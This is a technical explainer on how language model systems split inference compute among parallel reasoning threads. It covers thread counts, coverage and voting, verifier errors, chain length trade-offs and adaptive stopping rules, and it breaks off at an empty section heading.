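# How language model systems divide inference compute among parallel reasoning threads

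## What parallel reasoning threads are and what has to be decided about them

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Parallel reasoning means running the model on several lines of reasoning, or threads, about one problem at the same time and then combining the results. Developers use it to answer hard problems sooner or to make a correct answer more likely. Each extra thread uses compute (processor time and memory), so some part of the system has to determine how many threads to run, how long to run each one and how to use its result.

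### Why one long chain is slow

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes each token from all the text before it, so it cannot start on token 5,000 until it has produced token 4,999.

Running a model involves two kinds of work. In prefill, the model processes existing text, such as the user's question, in one parallel pass. In decoding, it generates new tokens one at a time. During both, the system stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache, so the model can continue a text without processing it again. Xie and Lian (2026) point out in *Adaptive parallel reasoning* that prefill is far more efficient than decoding. Some designs for parallel reasoning rely on that difference.

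A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, including intermediate steps, checks and false starts. Wei and colleagues described in 2022 how a prompt can get a model to write one, and developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models that reason at much greater length. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, so each one adds to the wait. Xie and Lian report waits of tens of minutes or even hours for tasks that need millions of tokens of exploration and planning.

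A long chain also runs out of space in the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can process at once. The question, the working and the answer all share this window. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top general-release model of that month, with a window of 1,000,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens. Even with that model, an exploration of several million tokens does not fit in one chain. Quality can also fall before the window is full, because abandoned attempts stay in the context and distract the model from relevant information, an effect known as context rot.

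*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 22, 26, 31 and 53 can make 27, since (53 − 22) ÷ 31 + 26 = 27. In the paper's illustration, a single chain tries one combination after another and fills its context window before it finds a solution. The experimental model's window was only 4,096 tokens, about 1/240 of the largest current ones, so a current product would fill its window only on much larger problems.

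### Threads, forks and joins

A thread is one sequence of reasoning tokens generated in order. An ordinary chain of thought is a single thread. Forking splits one thread into several, and joining brings their results back into one. These terms come from operating systems, which similarly spread one program's work over several processor cores.

In Pan and colleagues' system, a fork begins when the parent thread generates a spawn instruction with a list of messages, one for each child thread. The children all run the same model at the same time, each with only its own message as context. A child finishes by generating a join instruction that contains the text to send back. When the last child has finished, the parent resumes with its earlier context and the returned texts. In Countdown, the children send back a solution path if they find one and no path otherwise, so their failed attempts don't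 take up space in the parent's context window.

*ThreadWeaver* (2025) defines parallel threads in general terms. A spawn action creates one or more child threads, no child reads another's text before the join, and a "reducer" merges their outputs, for example by concatenating or summarising them. *Second Thought* (2026) cites systems that relax this isolation by having threads share one attention cache, so that each thread can take account of the others' partial work.

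Threads can fork directly after the question, so that the question is the only text they share. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the model answers the whole problem several times independently, and a program joins the threads by counting the final answers and returning the most common one.

Separate threads may also search more widely than one thread that keeps trying. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that parallel attempts give better results than attempts made one after another. The researchers tested three explanations: that sequential sampling lacks a step to combine the attempts, that its input grows too long, and that it explores fewer solutions. Narrower exploration had the largest effect in their tests on mathematics and coding questions, which used models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and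 Gemini 2.5 families.

### Counting tokens and waiting time

The total number of tokens generated across all threads measures how much compute they use. Waiting time is measured by the critical path, which is the longest chain of tokens that the model must generate one after another.

Suppose a model writes a 2,000-token opening and then forks into three threads of 3,000, 5,000 and 4,000 tokens. After the threads join, it writes a 1,000-token ending, for a total of 15,000 tokens. The critical path includes only the longest of the three threads, so it is 2,000 + 5,000 + 1,000 = 8,000 tokens. At a constant speed per token, the user waits a little over half as long as if the model had written all 15,000 tokens in one chain. If the model forks more than once, the critical path is the sum of the unforked stretches and the longest thread of each fork.

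Small changes to the example affect the two counts differently.

| Arrangement | Total tokens | Critical path |
|---|---|---|
| Three threads, as above | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| The same tokens in one chain | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| The 3,000-token thread ends after 1,000 tokens | 13,000 | 8,000 |
| The 5,000-token thread ends after 4,000 tokens | 14,000 | 7,000 |
| A fourth thread of 5,000 tokens runs as well | 20,000 | 8,000 |

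Ending a thread early saves compute, but it saves time only if that thread is the longest, and only until another thread becomes the longest. If all threads are the same length, adding a fourth to the first three increases compute by a third without lengthening the critical path, though on busy hardware it may slow the others down.

Neither count measures how full the parent's context window gets, which depends on what the join returns. If the join returns the complete text of the three threads, the parent ends with 15,000 tokens, as many as in the single chain. If each thread ends with a 200-token summary and the join returns only the summaries, the parent ends with 2,000 + 600 + 1,000 = 3,600 tokens. Either method works for a builder who wants speed, but a builder limited by the context window needs the summaries and has to accept the risk that a summary omits something the ending depends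 on.

### Five decisions

A system that can fork has to settle five matters for each problem.

1. Whether to split at all. A fork helps when parts of the work can go ahead without each other's results, such as separate cases of a proof, alternative approaches, or the check of one step while the next one proceeds. Xie and Lian contrast the sum 25 + 42 with a research-level question in geometry. A system that imposes the same parallel structure on both wastes compute on the sum and probably divides the geometry in the wrong way.

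2. Into how many threads. With independent samples, compute grows in proportion to their number, as *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) notes, and the benefit usually does not. In *DeepPrune* (2025), researchers ran four reasoning models 16 times on each of more than 100 mathematics and science problems and compared the attempts in pairs. In most cases over 80% of the pairs ended in the same answer. The researchers regard this as wasted computation. Some of it is useful, since a majority vote needs agreement before it can pick an answer, but a sixteenth thread that repeats the other fifteen adds very little.

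3. What task and what budget each thread gets. In majority voting every thread receives the whole problem. A parent thread of the kind that Pan and colleagues trained can write a different task for each child, which reduces duplicated work but makes the result depend on how well the parent divided the problem. The budget is usually a maximum length in tokens.

4. When to end each thread. A thread can run until it finishes or reaches its maximum length. A system can also prune it, which means ending it early because it looks unpromising or redundant. The join has to wait for the slowest thread, so one that wanders can delay everything. Pruning carries its own risk, because the thread that ends early may be the only one on the way to the correct answer.

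5. How to combine the results. A program can count votes, or a separately trained verifier can pick the best solution, a method known as best-of-N. The model can also read what the threads produced and write a conclusion. Votes suit problems with short answers that a program can compare, such as a number. They are of little use for an essay, and they discard a correct answer that only a minority of threads reached.

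The decisions depend on one another. If a system stops as soon as enough threads agree, that rule also determines how many threads it runs. The rule for combining results affects which threads the system can safely prune.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of teams of language model agents, divides the subject differently. It separates decisions about when to create new agents, which agent gets each task, how agents communicate, how to merge their outputs and when to stop. Communication is a separate decision because agents often exchange messages while they work, whereas isolated threads exchange nothing before the join. As of 4 May 2026, Zhang found no method in a curated collection of 84 entries that explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the stopping decision.

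### Where the decisions are made

A controller is whatever decides how a system shares compute among its threads. There are four places where a builder can put it.

- A fixed rule, which a developer writes in advance, treats every problem in the same way, for example by running 16 threads and returning the most common answer.
- A small trained network outside the reasoning model can take in signals about the problem or the running threads and give a decision such as "stop" or "add a thread".
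- The reasoning model itself can control the process by generating special tokens that open and close threads, provided that its training included them.
- An orchestrator is a language model that creates agents, each of them a thread or series of threads with its own context and tools, and gives them tasks.

The serving software, which runs the model on the processors, also allocates compute by controlling which threads run together and which threads' cached results stay in memory.

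Many systems will use more than one of these. For example, a model may choose the number of threads up to a limit set by the developer, and the serving software may then queue some of them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "learning to scale" for methods in which training, rather than a hand-written rule, determines when a model uses more computation on a problem. The phrase can cover both a separate network that makes this decision and a reasoning model that has learned to make it itself.

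In the first methods, the developer chose the form of the search. In 2022 Wang and colleagues sampled complete chains of thought and merged them by majority vote, and in 2023 Yao and colleagues arranged partial solutions as a tree and searched it with standard algorithms. In 2025 Pan and colleagues trained a model to fork its own threads on Countdown. *Parallel-R1* and *ThreadWeaver* followed in the same year with models that pause their main chain, reason along several paths and then resume. By May 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot had reported that an orchestrator in its Kimi K2.6 system could direct up to 300 sub-agents, which Zhang treats as the company's own claim. Coding products already offered parallel agents by then. Zhang cites OpenAI's Codex app, which manages several software-engineering agents at once, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which has built-in sub-agents. OpenAI added parallel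 agents to GPT-6 Pro on 16 October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and in November Google previewed a tool that turns one prompt into a team of agents, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*.

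## How many threads a problem is worth

Another thread is worth its compute if it is likely to turn a failure into a success. That depends on how hard the problem is for the model, how many threads are already working on it, and whether the system can pick out a correct answer once a thread has produced one.

### Coverage and the gain from one more thread

Suppose that one thread solves a problem with probability p, and that threads succeed or fail independently. A single thread fails with probability 1 − p, so all k threads fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage, also called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of them reaches a correct answer:

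coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The k-th thread makes a difference only if the k − 1 threads before it fail and it succeeds. It therefore adds

gain from the k-th thread = p(1 − p)^(k−1)

With p = 0.2, the first thread adds 20 percentage points of coverage, the fifth adds 8.2 and the tenth adds 2.7.

The gain formula also shows how to divide threads among several problems. Suppose a system has 12 threads for three problems, and a program can check the answers without error. The model solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the medium one 20% of the time, and it never solves the hard one.

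| p | Equal split | Coverage | Better split | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 threads | 0.9999 | 2 threads | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 4 threads | 0.59 | 10 threads | 0.89 |
| 0 | 4 threads | 0 | 0 threads | 0 |
| Problems solved on average | | 1.59 | | 1.88 |

The better split comes from giving each thread in turn to the problem where it adds most. The easy problem gets two threads, because the second adds 0.09 and a third would add only 0.009. The middling problem gets the other ten, since even the tenth adds 0.027. The last problem gets none. Each additional thread on a problem adds less than the one before, so no other split of the 12 threads does better.

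This procedure does not give the most threads to the hardest problems. For a given k, the gain from the k-th thread is largest when p = 1/k, so a tenth thread is worth most on a problem that the model solves one time in ten. In practice, every thread fails on some problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined the results of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and found 26 that none of the systems had resolved.

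### Estimating p

The chance p that a single thread solves the problem isn't known in advance, but a system can estimate it from past results on similar problems, a trained predictor of difficulty, or the first few threads. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, the estimate after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). It starts at one half and falls to one sixth after four failures and one twelfth after ten. Updating the estimate this way requires the system to detect failed threads.

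The average solve rate over many problems is a poor substitute for an estimate for each one, because it can make extra threads look far more useful than they are. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, attempts 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset and solves the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten threads would reach 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems and extra threads rarely help on those.

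Running some of the threads on a second model helps only modestly, for a similar reason. Solve rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, have a correlation of 0.80 across the MATH problems, so the two models mostly fail on the same ones. Mixing them would raise success by 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points.

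Iyengar runs a pilot to get usable estimates. The model attempts a set of problems with known answers, typically 8 to 64 times each, and the success counts show how difficulty varies across the set. A planning program then uses that spread, instead of a single average, to choose the number of threads for new problems of the same kind.

### Why coverage is not accuracy

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any thread gets it right. But a user receives only one answer, so the system also has to select a correct one, and in many domains no program can check whether an answer is correct.

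On a problem where each thread has a 40% chance of reaching the correct answer and a 45% chance of reaching one particular wrong answer, with the remaining 15% spread over other values, ten threads have coverage of 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. A majority vote over the same ten threads is right about 43% of the time, only slightly better than the 40% for a single thread. The vote's accuracy falls to about 29% with 100 threads and about 4% with 1,000, because adding threads makes the vote more likely to select the model's most common answer, which is wrong on this problem.

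Conversely, *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer that appears only 20% of the time still wins the vote if the other 80% of answers all differ. The outcome of the vote therefore depends on how wrong answers are distributed as well as on p.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting "backfires" on a problem if a vote over 64 samples is less accurate than one sample. The study tested two signals that take little compute to measure, agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty over individual tokens, but neither identified such problems in advance. According to a summary in Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), voting reduced two small models' accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the problems in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Overall accuracy may still rise when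 voting backfires on most problems, because a vote can lower the success rate on one problem from 10% to zero while raising it on another from 60% to nearly 100%.

Althoubi also tested whether long reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, using two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two picked at random were the same. On five sets of problems and at both sizes, this chance was higher with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, it rose from 38% to 51%. Agreement among a reasoning model's threads is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were scattered.

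Reasoning also has an opposing effect, because it reduces the model's errors. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Those are the problems where the distribution of wrong answers can decide the vote. The two effects roughly cancel, so a builder who looks only at overall accuracy will notice neither.

### Ways to combine the results

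Majority voting needs no extra model and costs almost nothing. Its weakness is that it ignores everything except the final answers.

A confidence-weighted vote gives more weight to threads with higher confidence in their answers, estimated for example from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* gives an idealised example with two possible answers, where each thread is right with probability 0.6 and correct answers always carry twice the weight of wrong ones. The weighted vote is then correct if more than a third of the threads are right, instead of more than half. With ten threads, this raises accuracy from 73% to 95%.

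Real confidence signals fall well short of that. Althoubi compared seven weighting methods with a plain vote, using eight open models, five benchmarks and eight samples per problem. The weighted vote was not better by a statistically significant margin in any of the 280 combinations. It chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and where the two differed, it was right in 56% of cases. The tests don't rule out gains with many more samples, or from methods that discard low-confidence threads, but weighting alone is not a promising use of a builder's time.

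Best-of-N, in which a verifier picks one attempt, can select a correct answer that would lose a vote. It also suits code, where two correct solutions rarely have identical text. Its success depends on the quality of the verifier, which may be a set of software tests, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) or another language model acting as a judge.

The remaining option is to have a language model read several attempts and write one answer. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model called AggLM to do this. It receives the problem with eight attempted solutions and an instruction to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. They trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each output against others for the same input. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

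In most of the training groups of eight attempts, the majority answer was already correct, and a model trained on all the groups improved little. Training only on groups with a wrong majority worked no better, because rewards were rare. The researchers therefore kept all the groups with a wrong majority and added half as many with a correct one. The table gives accuracy in percent on four mathematics competitions, with attempts from Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

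| Method, eight attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, for comparison | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Best-of-8, 72B reward model | 56.6 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| Vote weighted by the same reward model | 62.3 | 38.5 | 27.6 | 18.0 |
| Untrained model reads the attempts | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
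| AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Coverage | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

AggLM beat the vote on all four sets, and its advantage was largest when the attempts disagreed most. A reward model about 40 times AggLM's size did worse than the vote on three of the four sets, but it beat the vote on every set when the attempts came from the same small model with its reasoning switched off.

These results call for caution because each competition has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. Zhao and colleagues found that when AggLM worked from the attempts of an 8-billion-parameter model, it beat the vote by about one point on each AIME set and by 8.4 and 4.3 points on the HMMT sets. The method also adds a stage to the critical path, because the aggregator can't start writing until it has the attempts.

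Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, found a similar pattern with a model that merges its own threads. With eight threads, the 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 63.2% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 60.4% for majority voting. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 77.0% and 76.4%. Pasting the full threads into a small model that had not been trained to merge them was much worse than voting, and accuracy dropped from 47.1% with two threads to 35.7% with eight. Builders who want a model to read long attempts should therefore either train it to do so or shorten the attempts.

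*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training a single model both to generate attempts and to merge them. The set of attempts earns a reward if any of them is correct, which encourages variety, and the merged answer earns one only if it is correct. Unlike a vote or a verifier, a model that merges attempts can in principle produce a correct answer that none of them contained, so coverage isn't a strict upper limit on its accuracy.

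### How verifier errors grow in effect

A verifier that makes few mistakes on single answers can still mislead a system that shows it many. Let t be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A thread produces a correct, accepted answer with probability a = tp, and any accepted answer with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct one after N threads is

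success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, the share of accepted answers that are correct, does not depend on the number of threads, N. The second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, approaches 1 as N grows. Adding threads therefore raises the product toward the first factor but never above it.

Take a hard problem with p = 0.1 and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones.

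| Threads | Coverage | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 30 | 96% | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% |

The chance of submitting a wrong answer rises from 4.5% to 33% as threads are added, even though the verifier's error rate on each answer stays the same. Wrong attempts outnumber correct ones nine to one, so the small share of them that the verifier accepts makes up a third of all accepted answers. After about 30 threads, more compute barely improves results on this problem, but a verifier that accepted fewer wrong answers (a lower f) would raise the maximum success rate.

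For the same reason, a system should trust an answer less if it took many attempts to get. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. This chance equals the share of attempts that are wrong times the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts (f), divided by the share of all attempts that pass. If a verifier accepts all correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, about a fifth of accepted answers are wrong when one attempt in 20 passes, and about half are wrong when one in 50 passes.

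A system that submits the highest-scoring answer also favors whichever answer the verifier overrates most. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) proves that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest error among n scores grows in proportion to the square root of log n. The expected largest overestimate is about 1.0 standard deviations among 4 answers and 2.2 among 48. The overestimate grows slowly, but each new thread also becomes less likely to add a correct answer that the system lacked.

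*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew thousands of samples per problem. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, eventually passed 95%, while the accuracy of majority voting and two methods that used a reward model levelled off at around 100 samples. In Iyengar's analysis of the same data, majority voting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct stays near 43% on MATH while coverage reaches 98%.

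How strict a verifier should be depends on the number of threads. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering a single attempt through a language model judge at a medium threshold lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt to use instead. Iyengar's planner uses no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

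Asking several judges helps only if their mistakes differ. On MATH-500, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, and replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, the same change added 3.3 points with 16 threads.

A verifier's error rate also depends on the model whose answers it checks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch, so a team that upgrades its model and keeps its tests should measure f again.

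If wrong answers do harm, as faulty code in use does, the best number of threads can be small even when compute is free. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigned a penalty to each false positive, a wrong answer accepted as correct, and found that the number of attempts with the highest net benefit was low in each case. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, and answers accepted later, on harder tasks, are more often false positives. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the task.

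### When one long chain does better

The value of p depends on the problem, as assumed so far, and also on how long each thread can run. A builder with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between a few long threads and many short ones.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) identifies problems on which short threads fail no matter how many there are. In the simplest one, the model receives a shuffled list of connections that form two separate paths, and must say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. The paper treats a chain of thought as a series of lookups, each of which reveals the neighbors of one point. For paths of length L, it proves that L − 1 lookups always suffice, and that with (L − 2)/2 or fewer the answer is right exactly half the time.

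With L = 100, one chain of 99 lookups solves the problem, but a chain of 49 lookups can only guess between two answers and is right half the time. A majority vote over a million of these shorter chains is also right only half the time, because none of them has any information about the answer. Coverage would still be high, since at least one chain would almost certainly guess correctly.

The paper's second construction is a route with d junctions in a row. At each junction the chain takes either a short way or one twice as long, with no information about which is which. A chain with enough lookups for the long way at every junction, plus a small margin, almost always reaches the end. A chain with somewhat fewer lookups than the average route requires almost never does, even if it has more than enough for the shortest route. For a vote over chains with this smaller number of lookups to be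 right two thirds of the time, the number of threads must grow exponentially with d.

These proofs assume that a chain of thought works like a series of lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove a broader result without this assumption, for chains of constant length and under a standard conjecture in complexity theory. In their experiments with small models trained for the task and with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, shortening each chain slightly meant that many more chains were needed to restore accuracy, as predicted.

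Real tasks with many dependent steps can behave in the same way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 on tasks that require a long series of correct steps. It compared one chain of thought per step with a vote over many short answers that used the same number of tokens. Voting improved the result slightly but was far less effective than the chain of thought.

In competition mathematics, several parallel threads are often more accurate than one long chain. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave small reasoning models a budget of 16,000 tokens. Parallel threads were about 22% more accurate than a single chain that the researchers prolonged by inserting "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. That single chain is a weak baseline, since forcing a model past its natural stopping point can make its answers worse.

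*ParaThinker* offers a better comparison because its single chain could stop on its own. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, in percent, with the total token limit split equally among the threads.

| Total token limit | 1 thread | 2 threads | 4 threads | 8 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| 16,000 | 26.1 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 22.3 |
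| 32,000 | 28.3 | 34.8 | 38.1 | 35.0 |
| 64,000 | 27.1 | 35.8 | 43.3 | 41.5 |
| 128,000 | 27.4 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 48.1 |

With 8,000 tokens in total, eight threads get 1,000 each, which is too few for most of these problems, and accuracy drops sharply. With 128,000 tokens, all eight have room to finish, and they clearly beat the single chain. The single chain gains nothing beyond 32,000 tokens, partly because it has often stopped by then. Wen and colleagues also attribute this plateau to early mistakes, which are hard to undo. When they made the model continue from the opening of one of its own failed attempts, it recovered less often the longer the opening was.

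This suggests that builders should make each thread long enough to finish the kind of problem in question before adding more threads. If doubling the length limit still raises the accuracy of a single thread, it is too early to add more.

### Amdahl's law and the limit on speed

Extra threads can also shorten the wait, when they divide the work instead of repeating it. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, sets the limit. If a share q of the work can run in parallel and n threads divide it evenly, then

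speed-up = 1 / ((1 − q) + q/n)

Suppose a solution takes 10,000 tokens, of which 2,000 must be generated in sequence: reading the problem, planning the split and writing the conclusion. The other 8,000 can be divided among threads, so the parallel fraction q is 0.8. With eight threads, each generates 1,000 tokens, and the critical path is 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 tokens, a speed-up of 3.3. Sixteen threads shorten the path to 2,500 tokens, a speed-up of 4. Adding more threads doesn't reduce the 2,000 sequential tokens, so the speed-up always stays below 5.

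Real systems speed up less than the formula predicts, because threads are rarely of equal length. Splitting also adds work. If the parent needs 500 extra tokens to write instructions and read the results, the speed-up with eight threads drops from 3.3 to 2.9. On the path problem above, almost every step depends on the one before, so q is close to zero and threads save almost no time.

The law applies only when the total amount of work is fixed. In majority voting, every thread solves the whole problem, so the wait is at least as long as with a single thread. The benefit is greater accuracy.

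### Allocation by difficulty

Most systems receive problems of mixed difficulty. In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues varied the number of samples in a majority vote from question to question. In 2024, Snell and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and used the estimate to divide compute between search, which generates many candidates for a verifier to compare, and revision, in which the model rewrites its earlier answer.

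Using the same number of threads for every problem wastes compute on the easy ones. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) distinguishes this waste from overthinking, in which a model generates too many tokens in a single chain. Shortening the chains doesn't fix this waste, because easy problems still get more threads than they need.

Liang and Kawaguchi tested per-problem allocation with three open reasoning models. Their controller, a small network outside the model, starts each problem with four threads and can add more in stages, up to 48. It went beyond four threads 18% of the time on the easiest of MATH's five levels and 57% of the time on the hardest. It used 45% less compute than a majority vote over 48 threads on every problem. Accuracy was the same on MATH, at 82.4%, and slightly lower on AIME 2025, at 62.8% compared with 64.6%. When the researchers put no penalty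 on compute, the best fixed number of threads did marginally better than the controller.

Width rose with difficulty in that experiment, but under the gain formula it should fall again for problems that are nearly hopeless. The result is consistent with the formula because the models could solve many of the problems even at the hardest level. With a weaker model or harder problems, a controller that always gave more threads to more difficult problems would use most of its budget on problems where p is near zero.

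Extra threads also add less accuracy when the model is stronger. In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised the accuracy of reasoning models by 1.1 points, from around 95%. Models without reasoning started lower and gained 3.5 points. Voting corrected about a quarter of the errors in both groups, so the reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to correct. Seven of the eight threads are mostly wasted on problems that a model already solves this reliably, and a system that can recognise such problems can use the compute on harder ones.

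Iyengar compared the pilot-based planner with several fixed rules, including "always use the strongest model". The planner came within 0.8 points of the best allocation found in hindsight in every setting, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of it in one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, in a test with a simulated verifier, because small budgets did not cover even one sample from it. At the smallest budget, the planner drew three samples from a smaller model and solved 36% of the problems. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, the strongest-model rule was almost as good as the planner. A team with one model and a steady supply of similar problems may therefore gain little from planning.

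Even a good plan assigns threads before the system has seen any results. On CodeContests, Iyengar tried a variant that stops work on a task as soon as a program passes the public tests, and gives the unused budget to unsolved tasks. It raised success by an average of 0.56 points over the fixed plan with the same total budget. The gain was small because no model solved most of the tasks at all, so there were few tasks where the extra budget could help.

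## When to stop, prune or extend threads that are running

Once threads are running, a controller can use their finished answers, provisional answers and the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens to decide whether to end a thread, add one, or stop work on the problem. This evidence isn't available to a plan made before the threads start.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTempo*, treat these choices as a resource problem. They compare a controller, π, with a fixed budget under which every thread runs to its end before a vote. If C is the expected cost and A the expected accuracy, the controller should

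minimise C(π) subject to A(π) ≥ A(fixed)

A rule that reduces total tokens may increase waiting time, and the reverse can also happen. None of the four rules described below that end threads midway meets the accuracy condition on every benchmark in its own tests.

### Stopping once the vote is settled

The simplest evidence for deciding when to stop is a count of finished answers. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a stopping rule called Adaptive-Consistency, which later studies use as a baseline. The model produces one sample at a time. After each sample, the system calculates the probability that the leading answer would stay ahead if sampling continued indefinitely, and stops when this probability exceeds a threshold, normally 95%.

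To keep the calculation cheap, the rule looks only at the two most common answers, with v₁ and v₂ votes. Let θ be the leader's true share of the votes that go to these two. Before the first vote, the rule takes every value of θ from 0 to 1 to be equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After the votes, θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and the leader is truly ahead if θ is above one half. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the probability as

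P(θ > ½) = 1 − I½(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, available in any statistics library. The result equals the chance that v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most v₁ heads. For k votes that all agree, it is 1 − (½)^(k+1).

| Votes | Probability that the leader is truly ahead | Decision at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.9375 | continue |
| 4–0 | 0.969 | stop |
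| 5–1 | 0.9375 | continue |
| 6–1 | 0.965 | stop |
| 7–2 | 0.945 | continue |
| 8–2 | 0.967 | stop |

The rule therefore needs at least four samples. One dissenting vote raises the minimum to seven, and a second raises it to ten.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 datasets with three models. On average, it needed 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed budget, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo used 10 samples per question instead of 40, while the weaker Vicuna-13B, whose answers agreed less often, used about 22. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on newer reasoning models, comparing it with a vote over 64 threads on three mathematics competitions. The rule saved 64% of the tokens with Qwen3-8B and 28% with the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, at the same average accuracy.

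The calculation assumes that samples are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, which is false if threads read each other's work. It also assumes that no third answer will overtake the leading two. Aggarwal and colleagues compared this simplification with a calculation that covers all the answers and found similar accuracy. The simplified version took 0.03 milliseconds per decision, and the full one took 101.

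The third assumption is the uniform prior, which matters when two answers have similar probabilities. Suppose the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. The first four votes all go to the more common answer with probability 0.130, and all to the other with probability 0.026. Of the runs that stop at 4–0 on such a problem, one in six stops on the less common answer, although the chance calculated by the rule is 3%. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes later rules that use "anytime-valid" statistics, whose error guarantee holds no matter when sampling stops.

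Even a perfect estimate of the leader would identify only the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, 41% of runs stop on that answer after four votes, with a reported probability of 0.969. Threads from one model share the same weights and prompt, so they tend to misread a question in the same way. Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, which further weakens agreement as evidence that an answer is correct. Aggarwal and colleagues expect the stopping rule to fail wherever majority voting fails.

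Agreement between threads is stronger evidence when they use different methods. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates ordinary chains of thought with programs that compute the answer, and treats a match between the two as very strong evidence for that answer. It also runs the Beta test, in case one method suits the problem much better and settles on an answer without the other matching it.

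### Sampling in sequence or in parallel

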